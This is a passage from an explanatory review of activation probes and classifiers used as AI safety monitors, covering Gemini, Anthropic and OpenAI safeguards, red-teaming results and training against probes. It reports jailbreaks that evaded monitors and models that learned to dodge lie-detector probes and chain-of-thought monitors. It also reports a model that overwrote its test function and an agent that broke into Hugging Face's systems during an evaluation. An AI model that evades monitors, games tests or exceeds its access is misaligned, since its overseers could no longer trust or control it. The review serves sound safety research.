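In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors need activations from the original conversation. They asked four open models with 12 to 32 billion weights for moral judgements and hinted at the answer the user preferred. Monitors then predicted whether the hint had changed the model's answer. Some monitors used the original activations, while others used activations from the same model processing a paraphrase, the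 same words in a different format, or the original conversation with an extra instruction at the start.

In a Qwen 3 model with 14 billion weights, the monitor that used the original activations had an AUROC of 0.96. The monitors that used the same words in a different format or with an extra instruction both had 0.95, and the one that used paraphrases had 0.88. Across all four models and a second task with planted instructions, the original activations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The advantage was often larger on prompts where rewording changed whether the hint had affected the answer. These prompts were also the hardest to predict.

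A developer could probably monitor stored conversations by running them through the model again, with little loss of accuracy. But this would require the computation that a live probe avoids, and saving that computation is still the main argument for probes. The experiment doesn't show that a separate text classifier would do as well, because every monitor used activations from the model it was monitoring. These monitors were more powerful than ordinary probes, since they added trainable weights throughout the model and had access to the whole conversation. Oldfield and colleagues did not test requests for help with misuse, where the difference in accuracy might be larger or smaller.

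### When attackers change their prompts

The ranking of the Gemini monitors depends heavily on which attacks are in the test set. The selected probe missed 2.4 per cent of attacks made with published jailbreak methods, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 10.6 per cent. A developer who tested only these attacks would have concluded that the probe was the best of the three. Kramár and colleagues then had a language model rewrite short attacks as stories, and used a judge model to check that the rewritten prompts could still obtain harmful answers. The selected probe missed 42.5 per cent of these, Flash 20.7 per cent and Pro 33.9 per cent.

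The paper calls the rewritten set adaptive, but the rewriting model had one attempt per prompt and received no feedback. Kramár and colleagues had also tried an attacker model that learned from its failures over ten turns, but it did no better than ten independent first attempts. That result may reflect the limits of the attacker model, and it is weak evidence of what a skilled person could do with the same feedback.

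If each rewriting of a prompt had an independent 42.5 per cent chance of getting past the probe, an attacker who tried five would have a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. The failed attempts would also raise flags, which could help the developer identify the account. A test that scores each prompt separately doesn't measure either effect.

Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible. A fixed set of test prompts can reveal weaknesses and allow a fair comparison between monitors, but even a larger set would measure the miss rate only for attackers who don't react. Real attackers can drop the prompts that a monitor catches and reuse the ones it misses, so the miss rate in use can rise even though the probe hasn't changed.

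The Gemini probes also read only the prompt. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal can return while a model answers a disguised request, so a probe that also read the answer might catch some of the attacks these probes missed. Kramár and colleagues leave probing the answer for future work.

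## Human red-teaming and use in deployed systems

Developers invite human red-teamers to attack a protected system. Unlike stored prompts, red-teamers can adapt to the system's monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its monitors with red-teamers, redesigned the monitors three times, and ended up with a linear probe as the first check on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025).

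Constitutional classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tunes to recognise harmful exchanges. Their training examples are synthetic and follow a written set of rules, the constitution, which in this case covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first published version, from 2025, increased computation by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic, which made it hard to use in a product.

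### From separate classifiers to a cascade

Anthropic started with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Red-teamers found that attackers could evade classifiers that checked only one side of an exchange. Anthropic therefore replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then checks the answer together with the prompt, one batch of tokens at a time. The new classifier used 50 per cent more compute than the old pair because a larger model now processed the answers.

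To reduce the computation needed, Anthropic then built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first, about a third of the size of the second, checks every exchange and passes about 10 per cent on. Its threshold for flagging can be low because a flag only leads to a second check. Cunningham and colleagues used attacks from their internal red-teaming data to set this threshold, so that the classifier would flag the vast majority of them.

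The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, though much of the saving came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model. The first stage accounted for about 77 per cent of the cascade's compute because it had to process every exchange.

A probe can do the job of a separate classifier with very little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues use an open Gemma model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation as an example. A linear probe on all the layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

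### Training a probe to score unfinished answers

The probe has to produce a score after every token, because the system may need to stop an answer midway. Anthropic's probe joins the activations from all layers into one long list and calculates a score z for each token as any linear probe does, but it is trained in a new way.

The first change is to average each score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

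smoothed score at token t = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging scores over 16 tokens, like the rolling means in the Gemini study, keeps one stray high score from triggering a flag. For example, if harmless tokens score −2 and harmful ones score 3, the average rises above zero only when at least seven of the 16 are harmful. Much shorter or longer windows worked less well. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

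The second change deals with the labels, which apply to whole exchanges. Imagine two exchanges that open with the same harmless sentences, after which only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss treats the opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so it pushes the probe towards a useless 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss by how harmful the probe currently rates that point in the text:

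loss = Σ wₜ × (loss at token t), with wₜ = e^(smoothed score at t) / Σ e^(smoothed score at each token)

These are called softmax weights, and they add up to 1. The loss at a token is again the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, where the probability of harm is 1 / (1 + e^(−smoothed score)).

In a harmful exchange with just two positions, the probe might score the harmless opening −3 and the harmful part 2. The losses are then 3.05 and 0.13. A plain average would be 1.59, nearly all of it from the opening, so training would push the probe towards classifying the opening as harmful. The softmax weights are 0.007 and 0.993, which give a loss of only 0.15, so training barely changes the opening's score.

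If the same two scores came from an entirely harmless exchange, the losses would be 0.05 and 2.13, and the weighted loss would be 2.11, about twice the plain average of 1.09. Training therefore penalizes a confident false alarm heavily, which makes sense for a monitor that can end an answer with a single flag.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and combining them lowered it most. About 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and using fewer layers gave worse results. The probe beat the smaller of the cascade's two text classifiers and almost matched the larger one.

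For this comparison, each monitor's threshold was set so that it would refuse 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, and a threshold based on general chat doesn't control the rate of these false positives.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

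final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks anything with a final score above zero. An attack that scores 4 on the probe and −2 on the classifier has a final score of 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, so the system blocks it even though the classifier alone would have let it through. A harmless question that scores 1 on the probe and −3 on the classifier has a final score of 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8, so the user gets an answer.

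This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If their errors have equal variance and correlation ρ, taking their plain average multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes only 5 per cent of the variance, but with 0.4 it removes 30 per cent.

On the stored attacks, the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier were less correlated than the scores of the two text classifiers. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute. This result matters more than the lower correlation, which could also mean that one monitor is noisy. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which usually overstates performance, but equal weights did almost as well. The errors probably differ because the text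 classifiers are separate models that process the text, whereas the probe uses the protected model's own processing of it.

As in other cascades, the second stage can't correct what the first lets through, and in this system about 94.5 per cent of traffic never reaches the second stage.

### What the final system costs its users

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a new system runs alongside the existing one. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent, so fewer than one in 100 escalations ended in a flag.

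The monitors used 3.5 per cent as much computation as the original pair of classifiers. This follows almost exactly from the earlier figures. The two-stage cascade used 27.8 per cent as much computation as the original pair, and its second stage accounted for 23 per cent of that, or 6.4 percentage points. Replacing the first stage with a probe that needs almost no computation, and escalating 5.5 per cent of traffic instead of 10, leaves 6.4 × 0.55 ≈ 3.5 per cent. This percentage is relative to the original classifiers, so it doesn't mean that monitoring adds 3.5 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude.

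The 0.05 per cent flag rate is a smaller improvement than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38 per cent of the first published version, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of production traffic. The two designs in between refused 0.038 and 0.036 per cent, so adding the probe seems to have made refusals slightly more common.

A flag rate also includes both correct and mistaken flags. Even if every flag were a mistake, the false positive rate would be about 0.05 per cent, far lower than the rate for the Gemini probes in offline tests. But if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier examples, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct. Anthropic has not published the actual share of correct flags.

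### Vulnerabilities per query

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on many questions. Each tester tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. A language model compared each answer with a list of key details, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained such answers to more than five of the eight questions. The highest bounty was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

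The table shows the results for the four systems. The intervals are exact 95 per cent Poisson intervals calculated from the published counts.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
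| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but the counts are so small that chance matters a great deal. If testers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate, the number they find follows a Poisson distribution. An expected number of 0.025 would produce one or more only 2.5 per cent of the time, and 5.57 would produce one or none equally rarely, so the 95 per cent interval for a single event runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing the upper end by 198 thousand queries gives 0.028 per thousand, which is well inside the interval for the oldest system.

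Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so it helps to compare the systems directly. Testers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in the oldest and newest systems together, and the newest received 22 per cent of the queries to the two. If both were equally vulnerable, there would be a 15 per cent chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the newest. The evidence that the later designs as a group were less vulnerable than the oldest is somewhat stronger. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in them in 993,000 queries, and if nothing had improved, the chance of a result at least this good would be about 4.5 per cent. Both calculations assume that discoveries are independent, but a tester who finds one vulnerability can often find a variation on it, so the real uncertainty is larger.

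The tests also differed between systems. The oldest system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the last protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and scoring lists to practise on, and shifted the rewards towards universal attacks. Better-prepared testers should find more vulnerabilities, which would make the last two systems look worse than they are. The new questions could either raise or lower the number found.

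Time spent is an even rougher measure. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this was the longest minimum discovery time of any system. But the minimum of one discovery time will usually be longer than the minimum of 13, even if the system is no harder to attack. They acknowledge that every measure except the rate per query depends strongly on how much testing a system received.

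No bounty hunter found a jailbreak for the final system that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. None found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial effort. More skilled or better-equipped attackers may likewise find universal jailbreaks for the final system.

Even so, human red-teaming reveals problems that stored prompts can't. Anthropic learned during development and testing that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks. Testing the classifier alone would miss such a bug, because the classifier may work correctly while another part of the system fails to use it properly.

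### Gemini and Claude after these studies

Companies have published much less about the monitors in their newer products. Google has added misuse probes to Gemini, but the error rates that Kramár and colleagues report come from stored prompts, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes flag real users or miss real attacks.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a more recent model, should block. They should always block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as testing a client's defences by breaking in, which Anthropic expects to keep blocking until it can better restrict access to people it trusts. The classifiers should allow many low-risk requests and all benign ones, such as fixing known flaws in code.

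The classifiers also block many requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow. Anthropic sets the threshold with a safety margin, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin usually means more false positives and fewer missed attacks, but Anthropic doesn't give either rate. It also doesn't say whether the classifiers read activations. The Sonnet 4.5 probe took little compute, which would be a good reason to use one again, but the published description doesn't establish that Fable 5 has one.

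### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A count of jailbreaks gives equal weight to one that reveals something trivial and one that gives an attacker expert help. The high-risk threshold in Anthropic's bounty programme partly corrects for this, because it requires detailed answers to most of the questions. But the threshold doesn't account for how hard the attack is to use or how many people know about it.

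Anthropic has proposed a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, that includes both. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different tasks or targets it works on.
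- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Raters can raise this level but not lower it.

The rule matters because adding up the scores can understate some dangers. A jailbreak that works on one target, takes great skill and remains secret would score low on three axes even if it revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. Raters could raise its level for that reason, or because the developer has no quick way to fix it.

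The severity of a jailbreak can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in a common piece of software. The jailbreak would have been severe at that time, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability. Severity ratings from different years are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model behaviour.

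The scale could help developers decide which red-team findings to fix first and explain them to governments. It doesn't measure how well a monitor works, and Anthropic hasn't reported whether different raters would give the same jailbreak the same score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions work with industry partners on a common rating system but doesn't say whether they will use this scale.

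### Activation classifiers at OpenAI

OpenAI has been more explicit about its use of activations. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) introduced what the company calls activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, two of the three models in the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI trains them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

In higher-risk settings, the classifiers check the model's activations as it answers. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer, and a separate check determines whether to block or resume it. In all conversations with Sol and Terra, activation classifiers and an older kind of classifier also both check for biological and cybersecurity topics. If either flags a conversation, a reasoning model reviews it and blocks high-risk answers. Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three models, has only the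 older kind.

In OpenAI's topic cascade, an activation classifier can only request a review by the reasoning model, whereas in Anthropic's design the probe's score counts towards the final decision. OpenAI's approach makes the classifier's false positives less harmful to users, but it also lets the reasoning model overrule a correct flag.

OpenAI tested the topic cascade as a whole on difficult examples, some from real traffic and some synthetic. The table gives recall, the percentage of harmful cases that the system caught.

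| Area | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7 | 89.7 | 94.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9 | 79.8 | 80.6 |

The overall figures are higher than those for prompts or answers alone, which suggests that checking both catches some cases that a single check would miss. In cybersecurity, the gain over checking answers alone is less than one percentage point, so the two checks seem to miss mostly the same cases.

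These figures don't show what the activation classifiers contribute, because OpenAI gives no results for the classifiers alone or for the same system without them. The figures also lack a false positive rate. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models and that they can inconvenience harmless users. Without knowing how much of the blocked activity was harmful, readers can't tell how much of the increase comes from better detection and how much from a stricter threshold.

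### Red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI ran its own version of the feedback loop before releasing GPT-5.6. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0 per cent of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0 per cent in the first internal campaign and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

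The drop to zero is good evidence that OpenAI fixed this jailbreak, but little evidence about whether the model would resist others. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing so far, often within hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but UK AISI expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

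Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they immediately saw how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need more than a few hours to succeed. Still, these results are the best evidence that adding activation classifiers to a product doesn't make it robust, even with several other safeguards in place.

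OpenAI kept the activation classifiers for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches, in which attackers could see Astra's reasoning and the safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help exploit software flaws, and OpenAI responded with further fixes. The difference again suggests that whether red-teaming finds jailbreaks depends partly on who the attackers are and what they can see.

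Some of Astra's improvement comes from the model's own refusals rather than from monitors. In a test of cyber jailbreaks with the production safeguards off, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The comparison favours Astra, because attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models.

SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with safeguards. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it answered fewer harmless requests, 95.3 per cent compared with 99 per cent. The test measured the model's refusals and the safeguards around it together, so here too it is unknown how much of the gain came from the activation classifiers.

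OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, which would mean that Sol has activation classifiers and Luna doesn't.

### Monitoring models during training and internal use

Developers can also use activation classifiers to watch for harmful actions that no user requested. OpenAI expanded this kind of monitoring after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Until then, OpenAI had monitored its highest-risk training runs and internal uses, but not every run in which a model could use tools.

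OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system, in which activation classifiers run on every token the model generates and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

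OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are supposed to pause the activity. An agent could do a great deal in that time, so the system is better at limiting damage than preventing it.

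OpenAI requires this monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. In August 2026 it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Probes require little computation, so most of the increase presumably comes from the investigators.

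The scope and cost are therefore public, but OpenAI gives no detection or false positive rates. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also says that, based on retrospective testing, it believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This is plausible, but readers can't check it without the details of the test.

OpenAI has added a separate monitor for unauthorised actions when customers use Astra. It reads the model's chain of thought, its actions and the conversation. OpenAI says this monitor resembles the internal one, but doesn't say whether it also uses activations. An OpenAI post about the internal safeguards also describes monitors that evaluate Astra's chain of thought.

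Relying on the chain of thought is a concern because Astra can control what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage tasks. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check models beyond reading their written reasoning. Activation classifiers are an obvious candidate, but OpenAI has not published a test of whether they catch what the chain-of-thought monitors miss. It also does not say whether the classifiers' flags influence what a model learns in training. If they do, a penalty for being flagged could teach the model to avoid detection without changing its behaviour.

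## Experiments that train a model on its own probe results

A developer who has a good probe for deception may want to train the model to stop triggering it. The simplest way is to run the probe during training and penalise high scores. This could help because a judge who reads only the text may miss a fluent lie even when the activations show clear signs of it.

Training a model on its own probe results risks lowering the probe's score without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose a probe reads only the first of an activation's two numbers, and the model lies whenever the two add up to more than 2. The activation (3, 1) scores 3 and produces a lie. Training could bring the score down to 0 by changing the activation to (0, 1), which stops the lie, or to (0, 4), which doesn't. The score is the same in both cases, so the developer needs another way to check whether the model still lies.

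*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad ones that are harder to detect. Researchers have trained models to keep a behaviour while evading monitors that read their activations.

Penalties meant to improve behaviour have run into the same problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two cases. Chen and colleagues (2025) penalised changes along the direction for an unwanted personality trait, and the model began to represent the trait along other directions. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes in sparse-autoencoder features linked to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour a model can develop after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In the best setting, a penalty on 42 features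 cut misalignment by 95 per cent, and the model did better on the task it was meant to learn. But with a second pass through the training data, the model got around a penalty of this kind, so early success is weak evidence that the penalty will keep working over longer training.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

A developer can also change the activations during training, which leaves no score for the model to lower. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses it as a baseline, describes the steps:

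1. Fine-tune the model on the task and record how its activations change.
2. Break the changes down into their main directions, or into sparse-autoencoder features.
3. Have a person or another model read the texts that activate each one most strongly, and select those that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again with the selected directions removed: h′ = h − QQᵀh.
5. Stop removing them when training ends.

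Step 4 is the same calculation that Coalson and Hong use in fail-closed training, but CAFT uses it to teach the model its task without the unwanted concept. While a direction is removed at a layer, activity along it there can't affect the answer, so training doesn't push the earlier layers to strengthen it.

The method depends on the model having another way to learn the task. If either general malice or a narrow coding habit can explain the training data, removing malice leaves the model to learn the habit. But if the data require the unwanted behaviour, the model may learn it along a new direction, much as Coalson and Hong's models learned new ways to refuse.

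Choosing the directions is also harder than removing them. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing the leading directions without interpreting them as in step 3 eliminated the misalignment but also destroyed the model's ability to do the intended task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids labelling by finding the direction from the weight changes during fine-tuning. It then alters the weight updates rather than the activations, so the model can still use the concept. This would matter for a model that has to recognise malicious code to repair it.

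### Supplying an unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, from the same work by Chen and colleagues, adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning instead of removing it. This direction, called a persona vector, is the mean activation on answers that show a trait minus the mean activation on answers that don't. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't have to move in that direction to fit the data.

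Suppose some training data would raise a model's average score along an "evil" direction from 0 to 5. If the developer adds a vector during training that raises the score by 5, the weights don't need to change along that direction to fit the data. When the developer stops adding the vector, the score returns to 0. If the vector added only 3, training would change the weights to supply the other 2. Real models aren't this linear, so developers have to find the right strength by experiment.

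Unlike LAT, preventative steering trains on the bad answers, so it does not train the model to resist the trait. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses a simpler version, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour and the developer later removes the request.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that common training interventions, including inoculation prompting, can leave behind misbehaviour that appears only when something in the context triggers it. Given the exact prompt used in training, an inoculated model could behave worse than one that had not been inoculated. The study did not cover preventative steering, but the risk seems similar, so a developer should test a steered model on prompts that resemble its training data as well as on ordinary ones.

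### Scoring with probes on a frozen copy

A developer who wants to reward a probe's score can run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which training never changes. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, used this method to try to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights. The model being trained writes text, the frozen copy reads it, and probes on the frozen copy's activations supply the reward. A change in the trained model's activations therefore affects the reward only if it also changes the text.

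One probe finds factual claims in an answer and another estimates whether each is false. If a claim looks false, the model decides in a separate exchange whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the training reward is:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original model reads the text and rates its legibility and relevance. The reward is the product of these ratings and the probe score, so gibberish that scores well on the probe gets almost no reward.

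The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 points of this came from the model hallucinating less on its own. Another 35 came from the model hallucinating less in the rest of an answer after a correction was inserted, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31 per cent in the untrained model, so much of the benefit comes from using probes while the model runs.

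Prasad and colleagues found little sign that the model had learned to fool the probes. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it wasn't avoiding errors by making fewer claims. The reward probes also worked about as well on its activations as on the frozen copy's, although this check used a single training run. The probe that flags false claims wasn't used in the reward. On the trained model, 85 per cent of its flags were correct, and it caught 56 per cent of false claims.

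The probes cost about $3,800 to run over 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Gemini also labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so any mistake it made consistently would be hard to detect. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might teach the model to evade the probes.

### When a lie detector produces honest models

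Probing a frozen copy prevents only one kind of evasion, because the model being trained can still learn to write lies that the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when this happens. They used 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. They used 5 per cent of the examples to train a linear probe to detect lies from the original model's activations, then used the probe to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. These scores represent human raters who prefer a convincing lie unless something alerts them to it.

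If a model told lies at random and the probe caught a share d of them, the average reward for lying would be:

2 × (1 − d) − 1 × d = 2 − 3d

Lying earns more on average than the 1 point for honesty only if the probe catches fewer than a third of the lies. Yet an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained with reinforcement learning lied more than 85 per cent of the time once the probe's detection rate fell below about 70 to 75 per cent. The model had apparently learned which lies the probe would miss.

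Of the three conditions that favoured honesty, the most important was a high probe detection rate. After training with a probe that caught 95 per cent of lies, the model lied in 8 per cent of its answers, compared with 93 per cent after training with a probe that caught 57 per cent.

The second was a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence:

objective = reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

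When the probe caught about 70 per cent of lies, models trained with a low β told undetected lies about 90 per cent of the time, and raising β brought lying close to zero. β mattered much less when the probe caught about 90 per cent of lies.

The third factor was how freely the model could try out different answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns which ones get the most reward. Direct preference optimisation instead trains it on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, and this kept the rate of lying below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates.

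These results suggest setting a looser threshold in training than in use. Raising the false positive rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent increased the share of lies caught from about 68 to 91 per cent. In training, a false positive leads to an extra human review, whereas on live traffic it may block a harmless user.

The experiment used only one dataset, and the model was fairly honest to begin with. A more accurate reward model generally led to more lying at the same detection rate, so better training methods could make the problem worse. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that strong KL penalties are practical for the largest models, because developers use lower and lower values of β when training models to reason.

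Incentives probably explain much of the difference from Goodfire's result. Cundy and Gleave gave an undetected lie twice the reward of the truth, while nothing in Goodfire's training favoured false claims. Many real tasks are closer to Cundy and Gleave's setup. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model learned within about 100 steps to pass coding tests by overwriting the function that ran them, and it did so in 79 per cent of evaluations. The benchmark compares penalising flagged answers with leaving them out of training. Leaving them out avoids directly training the model to evade the probe, but cheating the probe misses still earns full reward.

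### The case for a held-out probe

Many safety researchers oppose any use of model internals in training because they want to keep those internals for testing. If a developer trains only on a model's answers, probes can still detect problems that don't show up in those answers. Once the developer also trains against the probes and they stop flagging a problem, it is unclear whether training removed the problem or only kept the probes from detecting it.

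*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay by a researcher who worked on CAFT, argues against the taboo on training with internals. It argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that experiments should settle whether internals are a more fragile proxy than others. Internals might also capture things that answers can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* adds that developers now mostly train a model, evaluate it and try again, with no way to steer it during training.

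The essay also questions how much there is to lose, since its author doesn't yet trust any lie detector and thinks only misuse probes have proved important. But companies already rely on misuse probes, so the possible loss there is concrete. A critic of the essay worries that developers will adopt any technique that seems to work unless someone first proves it hides problems, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

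Both sides are partly right, and the choice of technique matters more than the general principle. The essay's author expects training on internals to work best when the model has an acceptable alternative that is easy to learn, which fits the experiments above. The author worries most about probes that developers keep retraining as the model changes, because this could eventually produce a model that no simple probe can read. After training against a fixed probe, a developer might still be able to fit a new one.

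Steven Byrnes accepts the standard objection in *In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop* (2026), but describes a design that partly avoids it. He argues that the human brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and that rewards change desires without directly rewriting the beliefs that trigger them. Probing beliefs in a system like this would be safer, because the reward wouldn't directly change what the probe reads. Language models lack this separation, and even a system that had it would be rewarded for repeating any deception the probe happened to miss. Frozen-copy scoring has the same strength and weakness, as Cundy and Gleave's results show.

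It makes sense to keep some probes out of training, as Cundy and Gleave recommend, whatever a developer trains on. A held-out probe should use different data and preferably different layers or another design, or it may share the training probe's blind spots. It also becomes less useful if the developer keeps retraining until it no longer flags the model. Suppose every training run produces a deceptive model, and the held-out probe has an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each one. Each model has a 10 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent. Developers should therefore count how often they consult a held-out probe and keep another for the final check.

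### Hiding refusal from attackers and probes

At every training step, INSEP recalculates the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and makes the two sets of prompts overlap along that direction. This resembles training against a probe that the developer keeps refitting. A monitor that reads the same direction should therefore fail along with the attack.

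In the small Llama model that Brugere and colleagues tested, a new linear probe could still separate the two groups almost perfectly after INSEP training. The researchers also measured the distance between the groups in units of their spread, but this distance shrank much more than the AUROC suggests. The last two columns below estimate what share of harmful prompts a linear probe would catch at two false positive rates, assuming that scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread.

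| INSEP training | Distance | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
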